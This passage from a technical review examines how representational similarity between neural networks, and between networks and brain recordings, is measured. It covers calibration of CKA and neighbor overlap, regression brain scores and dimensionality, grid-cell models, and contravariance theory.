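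| Family | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, each doubling of the number of parameters raised the raw score by 0.024 and the highest chance level by only 0.0063, so the trend remained after calibration. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families.

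These results neither establish nor rule out global convergence. The study included only three sizes each of OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The order of the steps is not the whole explanation, because calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend on LLaMA-1, to −0.88. The researchers had predicted that it would not.

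Preprocessing had an even larger effect. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before scaling each sample's representation to length one. With clipping, the middle layers of BLOOMZ showed trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap after the average chance score was subtracted. Without clipping, the trends reversed to −1.00 and −0.92. Neighbor overlap depends less on width than CKA does, but a few extreme values can still reverse its trend.

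### How local is the agreement?

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models agree on which samples are neighbors but not on how close those neighbors are. They base the claim about closeness on CKA with a Gaussian kernel. With a very narrow kernel, raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were near 0, and for most pairs of models the score did not differ significantly from chance.

This is weak evidence that the models disagree about local distances. At a distance of five times the width parameter, the Gaussian function has fallen to 0.000004. If few samples lie closer together than that, the Gram matrix is nearly the identity matrix for any model. Shuffling leaves an identity matrix unchanged, so the calibrated score would be near 0 whether or not the models agreed.

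The models disagree about the order of many distances, so differences in spacing alone do not explain their low CKA or the gap between CKA and neighbor overlap. *From Plato to Aristotle* tested this by fitting the distances of one model to those of the other. For the typical pair, allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch.

Neighbor overlap can also come from agreement that is not very local. Suppose two models divide 1,024 samples into the same 16 topics of 64 samples each, but arrange the samples within each topic in unrelated ways. A sample's ten nearest neighbors in each model all come from the 63 other samples in its topic, so the expected overlap is 10/63, or 0.16. This equals the highest score in the original comparison of language and vision models.

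Larger test sets help separate coarse from fine agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* describes a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues in which the overlap between the k nearest neighbours in vision and language models collapsed on larger sets, unless k grew in proportion to the number of samples. They concluded that the models share only coarse structure. With k fixed at 10, a larger set makes the test stricter, because the ten nearest of 256 images are the closest 4%, while the ten nearest of 16,384 are the closest 0.06%.

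*From Plato to Aristotle* found that the median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. If the models agreed only on a fixed set of topics, a 64-fold increase in images would have reduced the overlap about 64-fold. The overlap fell only about 11-fold, so the models seem to share some finer structure as well. When k grew in proportion to the number of images, n, the overlap was much more stable. Scores from test sets of different sizes are therefore comparable only if k/n is the same.

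### What shuffling leaves uncorrected

Calibration counts any link between two systems as similarity, including one that comes directly from the inputs. Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks and found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero. This result cannot hold for all inputs. If two random linear maps each turn D independent input dimensions into p features, their true CKA is about

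$$\frac{p}{p+D}.$$

With 100 input dimensions and 1,000 features, the similarity score is 0.91 because both maps roughly preserve the distances between inputs. Shuffling one of them destroys this agreement, so the control is low and the calibrated score remains high. The score is near zero only when the inputs have many more dimensions than the maps have features. The random networks tested by Cui and colleagues scored so high because photographs have strong similarity structure.

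Restricted shuffling can address part of the problem. In the example with 16 topics, shuffling samples only within their topics would raise the chance level from 0.01 to 0.16 and show that the models share no structure finer than the topics. But the researcher has to know the topics in advance.

Calibration also doesn't remove CKA's emphasis on large components. Each of the two layers that shared only one component, which held 80% of the variance, has a participation ratio of about 1.6. With 1,000 samples, their chance level is about 0.002, so the calibrated score is still 0.999. For the same reason, calibration would not remove the block that a few images produce in large networks.

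*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the Platonic hypothesis on philosophical grounds. Measures based on covariance cannot determine what a representation is about, because a state that tracks one property also tracks whatever regularly accompanies it. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would require examining how models use their representations in tasks.

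### Noise and the amount of training data

Even a real increase in similarity need not come from model size. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy datasets from the same source and measured how well nearest neighbors in one predicted distances in the other. For a linear network with one hidden layer, they derived the similarity exactly under simplifying assumptions. Let S be the ratio of signal variance to noise variance, and α the number of training samples divided by the number of input dimensions. The correlation between the two networks' hidden representations is

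$$\rho=\frac{S}{S+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}\ \ (\alpha>1),\qquad \rho=\frac{\alpha S}{S+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\ \ (\alpha<1).$$

| Training samples per input dimension | Correlation, S = 1 | Correlation, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Similarity always rises with the signal-to-noise ratio, but more training data can lower it. Similarity is lowest when the network has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. At that point, small amounts of noise change the fitted weights the most, and the noise differs between networks. The hidden layer in this model is effectively one-dimensional, so CKA on ample test data would be ρ².

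Simulations agreed with the formula, and nonlinear networks showed the same general pattern, including networks that classified real data in which some labels were wrong. Umar and Laio also found that better performance on new data did not always go with greater similarity. This complicates the Platonic hypothesis, which links convergence to capability. The BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA models in the image–caption comparison differ in training data as well as size, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference made some of them more similar to vision models.

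## Brain recordings: regression scores, dimensionality and model rankings

Neuroscientists rely heavily on regression to compare networks with brains. An *encoding model* predicts each recorded neuron's response from the features of a network layer, and its score measures how well the predictions match responses to images not used in fitting. Brain-Score, a public leaderboard launched in 2018, ranks networks by such scores. Many very different networks score almost equally well, so a modest bias can change which one ranks as most similar to the brain.

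### From network features to a brain score

A widely used benchmark contains recordings from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two macaques that viewed 3,200 images of objects on natural backgrounds. In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) scored network layers on this benchmark in four steps.

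1. Reduce the layer's activity to 1,000 principal components, to save computation.
2. Divide the images into ten parts. Fit a regression on nine parts, predict the responses to the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test.
3. Correlate the predicted and measured responses at each site, average over the ten parts, and take the median over sites.
4. Divide by the noise ceiling, which here is the correlation between responses from two halves of the repeated presentations, and square the result.

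A median correlation of 0.6 with a ceiling of 0.8 gives a score of 0.56. The score can exceed 1 because a perfect model's predictions contain no measurement noise, so they can correlate with the measured responses more strongly than two noisy halves correlate with each other. This does not affect the networks' ranking, since they all share the same divisor.

The regression in step 2 is usually *partial least squares* (PLS) with 25 components. PLS first finds the weighted sum of the features, with the total size of the weights fixed, that has the largest covariance with the responses. It then finds further sums that explain what remains, and predicts the responses from all 25. Covariance is correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so PLS favors a sum that varies strongly across the network's responses over one that varies less but correlates equally well with the neurons. *Layerwise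 complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) uses the same settings for V1 and V2, with recordings from only 102 and 103 neurons.

Ridge regression, the main alternative to PLS, also favors strong directions. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) found in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* that the two methods rank networks in nearly the same order.

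### Why richer networks predict better

Testing a regression on held-out images removes the inflation in its score that comes from fitting chance patterns in the training data. A network that represents more things still has an advantage, because a regression that predicts brain responses from network features doesn't penalize features that the neurons lack.

Suppose images vary along 100 independent, equally strong dimensions, and a brain region encodes ten of them. One generic network encodes 20 dimensions picked at random and another encodes 80, so on average they include two and eight of the region's ten, respectively. A specialized network encodes five of the region's dimensions and nothing else. With ample noise-free data, the scores are as follows.

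| Network | Regression, network to region | Regression, region to network | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, 20 dimensions | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Generic, 80 dimensions | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Specialized, 5 dimensions | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The usual regression ranks the large generic network first, although that network's dimensions were chosen without regard to the region. CKA and the reverse regression both rank the specialized network first. A shuffled control would score near or below 0 for every held-out regression in the table, so the researcher could not use it to detect the problem with the usual regression's ranking.

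Elmoznino and Bonner used simulations of this kind to predict how dimensionality would relate to scores in real networks. If networks differ mainly in which dimensions they share with the brain, their scores should be unrelated to their dimensionality. If brain-like networks tend to have a particular dimensionality, scores should peak there. If networks differ widely in dimensionality and all overlap with the brain to some degree, scores should rise with dimensionality.

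### Dimensionality and prediction in real networks

Elmoznino and Bonner then examined 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks, most of them ResNets. The networks had been trained to classify objects, trained without labels, or left with random weights. The researchers averaged each feature over positions in the image, then computed each layer's participation ratio from its responses to 10,000 photographs. The ratio therefore reflects the variety of features in a layer but not how they vary across space.

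Layers with a higher participation ratio predicted IT responses better, and the correlation was strong. It held among layers at the same position in the same architecture, which have equal numbers of units, so neither depth nor layer size can explain it. It also held separately for untrained networks, networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. Human fMRI responses from the lateral occipital region, which supports object recognition, gave a similar result. The correlation was weaker in most other visual regions and absent in macaque V1, where the stimuli were synthetic textures.

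RSA showed the trend too, although it fits no weights, so flexible fitting cannot be the whole cause. The table suggests that shared dimensions also contribute. CKA, which equals one form of RSA for Gaussian data, doubles from the smaller generic network to the larger one because the larger one shares more dimensions with the region.

Other comparisons found little or no relation. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) reports that the number of features in a network's best layer did not correlate significantly with its IT score. For V4, the correlation was 0.46 among layers with more than 1,000 features. These results are weak evidence about the participation ratio, since a layer can have many units but few effective dimensions.

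A 2022 preprint by Conwell and colleagues is a more direct challenge. It found higher dimensionality in trained networks than in untrained ones, but no correlation between dimensionality and prediction of visual cortex across diverse trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that the preprint mixed convolutional networks, transformers and other designs, whose normalization steps change the eigenvalues independently of what the networks have learned. They add that the preprint measured dimensionality without averaging over image positions, which weakened the trend in their own data. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows their finding, because a participation ratio cannot explain why a transformer beats a convolutional network if the ratio means something different in each.

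Language and speech models show a related pattern. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) used each layer of six language models and three speech models to predict brain responses to podcasts. They also measured each layer's *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe the curved surface on which its activity lies. The table gives the rank correlations between a layer's intrinsic dimension and how well it predicted brain responses. ECoG is recorded with electrodes on the surface of the brain.

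| Recording | Language models | Speech models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, three people | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| ECoG, nine people | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Linear estimates of dimensionality gave weaker results. The relation also varied between models, and in the smaller version of the speech model WavLM it was −0.14 for fMRI.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the middle layers of language models build abstract features of meaning, which raise both the intrinsic dimension and the brain score. They do not treat dimensionality as the cause of good prediction. When they trained models further to predict brain responses, both the intrinsic dimension and the semantic content of the layers rose. This supports a link between intrinsic dimension, semantic content and brain prediction, but does not show which one produces the others.

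### Separating eigenvalues from alignment

The participation ratio depends only on a network's eigenvalues, so it cannot show whether the network's strong components are the ones that matter for the brain. Canatar and colleagues derived a formula that includes both. Let m be the number of training images, $\lambda_i$ the variance of the network's activity along its i-th principal component, and $W_i$ the share of the neural responses' variance that lies along the corresponding eigenvector. For ridge regression, the expected prediction error, as a share of the variance of the responses, is

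$$E=\frac{1}{1-G}\sum_i W_i\left(\frac{\kappa_{\text{eff}}}{m\lambda_i+\kappa_{\text{eff}}}\right)^2,\qquad G=\sum_i\frac{m\lambda_i^2}{(m\lambda_i+\kappa_{\text{eff}})^2}.$$

The effective penalty $\kappa_{\text{eff}}$ solves

$$\kappa_{\text{eff}}=\kappa+\kappa_{\text{eff}}\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{m\lambda_i+\kappa_{\text{eff}}},$$

where κ is the penalty that the researcher sets. With more components than training images, the effective penalty stays above zero even if κ is zero, because the data cannot determine all the weights.

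The squared factor in the sum is close to 0 when $m\lambda_i$ is much larger than the effective penalty, and close to 1 when $m\lambda_i$ is much smaller. Regression therefore needs fewer images to learn strong components than weak ones. The error is small if most of the neural variance lies along components that the regression has learned.

A higher participation ratio can make prediction worse. The table shows the error with 1,000 training images, no penalty, and noise-free responses that lie entirely within the network's 2,000 components.

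| Variance of the network's components | Participation ratio | Error if responses lie along the first ten | Error if they lie along the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the first ten, 0.001 for the others | 14 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Equal for all 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Equalizing the components ruins an almost perfect prediction in one case and barely helps in the other. This result is compatible with the positive trend in Elmoznino and Bonner's data, because real networks with few effective dimensions may only weakly represent, or entirely miss, much of what IT encodes. If so, a network with more effective dimensions gains more predictive accuracy than it loses.

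Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 stages of 32 networks. They used 3,200 object images for V4 and IT but only 135 texture images for V1 and V2, and trained on 60% of each set. The predicted errors explained 97% of the variance in the measured errors for V4 and IT, and 90% for V1 and V2.

They then paired the eigenvalues from a network's first or last stage with the alignment, $W_i$, from either stage, and calculated the error each combination would give. For IT, the late-stage alignment reduced the error. For V1, the early-stage eigenvalues reduced the error, and the source of the alignment made little difference. A network's early layers can therefore predict V1 best because of how they distribute variance, without matching the directions of V1 responses any better than late layers do. The V1 stimulus set was small, so this result needs some caution, but it complicates the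 usual reading of such matches as evidence of a shared processing hierarchy.

Training improved prediction in V2, V4 and IT far more than in V1. Canatar and colleagues attribute the improvement to better alignment with the neural responses. Elmoznino and Bonner found that trained networks also have higher participation ratios, so anyone comparing trained with untrained networks could mistake an effect of alignment for an effect of dimensionality. This confound would not explain the trend they found among untrained networks alone.

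### Equal scores, different errors

Two networks can have the same prediction error for different reasons. Write $\tilde W_i$ for the part of the error that comes from component i, so that the parts add up to E. Canatar and colleagues summarize them with a radius and a dimension,

$$R=\sqrt{\sum_i\tilde W_i^2},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\tilde W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\tilde W_i^2},\qquad E=R\sqrt D .$$

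D is the participation ratio of the errors, and it distinguishes a network that lacks one important variable from one that has small errors in many. Suppose network A misses 40% of the neural variance along a single component, and network B misses 0.4% along each of 100 components. Both have an error of 0.40, but network A has a radius of 0.40 and a dimension of 1, while network B has a radius of 0.04 and a dimension of 100.

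Real networks with similar errors differed in both radius and dimension. Training reduced the radius in V2, V4 and IT but increased the dimension, so the remaining error was smaller and more spread out. Canatar and colleagues present these quantities as a way to explain scores, not as a better score. A network's radius and dimension do not by themselves show whether it resembles the brain.

### Grid cells and the case against maximizing scores

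A sharp criticism of regression scores came from research on navigation. Grid cells, in the medial entorhinal cortex of mammals, fire when the animal is at points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Several studies had reported that neural networks develop similar units when they learn to track their position from their velocity. In 2021, Nayebi and colleagues reported that such networks predicted recordings from the medial entorhinal cortex of mice very well, and concluded that they were excellent models of the region.

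Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, dispute that conclusion. They had trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Most succeeded, but few developed anything like grid cells. Grid-like cells appeared reliably only with a training target that earlier researchers had designed to produce them, and this target did not improve navigation. The high-scoring networks also failed to reproduce a basic property of the brain's grid cells, which come in several groups with different spacings.

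Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the scores are high because richer networks give regression more patterns to combine. They found that the published scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the participation ratio, so each doubling of the ratio added about the same amount. They predicted the same relation for other senses and species, and cite Elmoznino and Bonner's macaque data and a study of human hearing as confirmation. Cheng and colleagues describe the relation in the hearing study as weaker.

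Linear regression can predict grid cells from a network that has none. A lattice pattern is approximately the sum of three striped patterns oriented 60° apart, so a network whose units each respond in such stripes can predict a grid cell almost perfectly. Invertible linear maps of the predictor don't change the regression score, so the score cannot distinguish stripes from lattices as long as one is a weighted sum of the other.

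A later position paper, *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2024), builds on this to argue that researchers in the field never agreed on what makes a good model, adopted prediction as a proxy, and then selected networks to maximize it. The paper calls this an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimize for it. On this view, researchers who search for better scores mostly rediscover what linear regression favors. A companion version, *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, describes the method as overused and recommends a wider range of evidence.

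The grid cell case shows that a network can score highly even when its single neurons have the wrong tuning. It is less clear that dimensionality produced the high score, because a correlation across networks cannot separate the effect of dimensionality from the effects of everything else that varies with it. The broader claim, that regression scores mostly reflect the method's own biases, is also hard to reconcile with Canatar and colleagues' finding that training improves alignment with IT.

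### Is cortex itself high-dimensional?

If a brain region has many dimensions, a good model of it needs many too, so a preference for high-dimensional networks is partly justified. Large recordings from mouse V1 support this possibility. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* recounts that the explained stimulus-related variance in these recordings kept growing as researchers added principal components, though the variance of successive components fell fast enough to keep the neural code robust to noise.

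Elmoznino and Bonner observe that the eigenvalues of their best networks approach a 1/i decline, where i is the rank of the component. Theorists have proposed this as the slowest decline that still lets responses change smoothly with the image. A representation with this decline over 1,000 components has signal in every one, but its effective dimensionality, as measured by the participation ratio, is only 34.

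Among the best networks, those with a high participation ratio also learned new object categories more easily. The researchers took 50 unfamiliar categories, averaged the activity for 50 images of each, and assigned each new image to the category with the nearest average. This suggests why a flexible visual system might benefit from many dimensions.

These results don't show that high-dimensional networks predict cortex well because cortex is also high-dimensional. Elmoznino and Bonner state that their method cannot measure the dimensionality of cortex. Their theory predicts that high-dimensional networks have an advantage even if the brain's code has few dimensions. They suggest using such networks to create images that vary along as many independent dimensions as possible, then checking whether the dimensionality of cortical responses keeps pace with that of the images or levels off.

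Predicting the network from the brain can also distinguish the two possibilities, because features the brain lacks then lower the score. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) argues for mapping in both directions, as one would between two animals. But the reverse score has to be compared with the score between animals, because 168 recording sites would leave much of a network with many features unpredicted even if the whole brain region contained all of those features.

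*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as successful if its internal activity differs from an individual brain's no more than individual brains differ from each other. The corrected CKA between two macaques fell from V1 to IT, which shows how much this standard can vary between regions.

### How stable are the rankings?

A 2024 study by Soni and colleagues compared common similarity measures across several brain datasets and many models. The measures gave inconsistent results within and between models, which undermined some published conclusions, according to *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), a survey later updated to include the study. Soni and colleagues also found that researchers often chose a measure for its mathematical elegance or compatibility with earlier work, without asking whether it suited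 the problem. They state in their title that conclusions about alignment with the brain are "profoundly impacted" by the choice of measure.

Measures with different invariances can easily disagree, as regression and CKA did about the three example networks. Switching between two kinds of regression changes the results far less, as ridge regression and PLS show by agreeing closely. So if several regression methods rank models the same way, that is only weak evidence that a different kind of measure would give the same ranking.

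A ranking can also change without a change of measure. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) starts from the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, and adjusts its weights to raise or lower its IT score without changing its function.

| Comparison | Range of IT scores |
|---|---|
| One network, images and sites used for the adjustment | 0.618 to 0.719 (0.101) |
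| One network, new images and sites | 0.039 |
| All the trained networks compared | 0.075 |

On the original data, scores varied more across versions of one network than across all the trained networks, and its highest-scoring version beat every trained network. The benchmark's cross-validation did not prevent this because it tests the regression weights on new images but does not detect whether the network was tuned to the whole dataset. The range on new images and sites is a fairer estimate of the real change, and is still about half the spread between networks. Two networks that differ by 0.03 on this benchmark could therefore compute the same function, although deliberate adjustment is an extreme case and ordinary training may rarely produce such differences.

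### Which dimensions of the response does a model recover?

A single score also doesn't show which parts of the brain's response a network predicts. Canatar and colleagues divide the error among the network's components, which differ between networks. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses directions in the brain's response space, so that all networks are compared on the same directions.

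1. Split the repeated presentations of each image into two halves at random, and predict the voxel responses in one half from those in the other. Repeat with many splits.
2. Find the directions in voxel space that these predictions recover most consistently. Each direction $u_j$ receives a weight $\omega_j$ for how reliably it recurs.
3. Predict the same voxels from a network or from another person's brain. Let the columns of Q be perpendicular directions of length one that span the predicted response patterns.
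4. Compute the coverage of each direction, $\lVert Q^\top u_j\rVert^2$, which is 1 if the direction lies within that span and 0 if it is perpendicular to it.

The *recovery profile* shows the average coverage of the first k directions, weighted by $\omega_j$, as k increases.

Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to fMRI recordings from visual areas V1 to V4 in eight people who viewed the same 515 natural images. The first three directions held 88.6% of the total weight on average. When one person's recordings were used to predict another's, coverage averaged 0.959 for the first direction and 0.868 for the first ten. Some trained networks and some networks with random weights reached similar prediction accuracy but had different profiles.

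The small number of reliable directions is compatible with the evidence for high-dimensional codes in mouse V1. Nakamura and colleagues count only the directions that predictions recover repeatedly from noisy voxels and a modest set of images, so they may miss weak ones.

The profile also emphasizes the directions with the most weight. If the first three directions hold 88.6% of the weight, a network that recovers only those three still has an average coverage of at least 0.886 over the first ten. Coverage measures whether a direction lies within the span of the predictions, not how accurate the predictions along it are. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend reading the profile alongside prediction accuracy.

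### When linear agreement implies more

*Contravariance Theory*, by Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi (who led the disputed grid cell study), defends linear comparison. It argues that hard tasks have few efficient solutions, so two networks that agree up to a linear map must often also agree unit by unit.

The main theorem of *Contravariance Theory* concerns two networks with similar layered architectures. The networks are *weakly aligned* at a layer if a linear map, plus a constant, turns one network's activity into the other's without losing information. They are *strongly aligned* if their individual units match one to one, up to rescaling. The argument starts from the assumption that weak alignment is exact at two successive layers.

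1. Between the layers, each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Its output therefore bends where the input crosses zero.
2. If the task makes use of the unit, this bend affects the next layer.
3. A linear map that loses no information cannot remove a bend. Since such a map links the next layers of the two networks, both must bend in the same places.
4. Each bend belongs to a particular unit, so the units that the task uses must match.

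If solving the task requires at least q of the layer's d units, at least a fraction q/d of them must match. For example, if a task requires at least 600 units in a layer of 1,000, at least 60% must match. A second group of theorems shows that, for efficient solutions to hard tasks, linear agreement at the last layer implies linear agreement at all earlier layers.

Yamins and Nayebi also reject dimensionality as an explanation for the success of linear comparisons. They argue that a large supply of features alone would not explain why successive network layers match successive brain areas in the right order. Canatar and colleagues' results support this argument for IT, where alignment made the difference, but not for V1, where eigenvalues alone gave early layers their advantage.

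Applying the theorem to brains requires further assumptions. One version guarantees approximate matches when agreement is approximate, but scores of 0.6 to 0.7 on the IT benchmark leave much of the responses unexplained, and recordings sample only a few neurons from each area. The theorem also covers networks that use most of their units, but many trained networks are far larger than their tasks require, which lowers the guaranteed share. In Han and colleagues' simulations, regression sometimes picked the wrong architecture even with noise-free responses.

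Yamins and Nayebi conclude from these theorems that the choice of measure matters little when the task is hard enough. This conclusion does not extend to CKA, because they also prove that CKA can approach zero between networks that compute the same function. Strong alignment allows each unit to have a different scale. The toy pair from the first section is strongly aligned in this sense. Regression gives it a score of 1 in both directions, but its CKA is 0.47 and its RSA score with squared distances and a Pearson correlation is −0.04.
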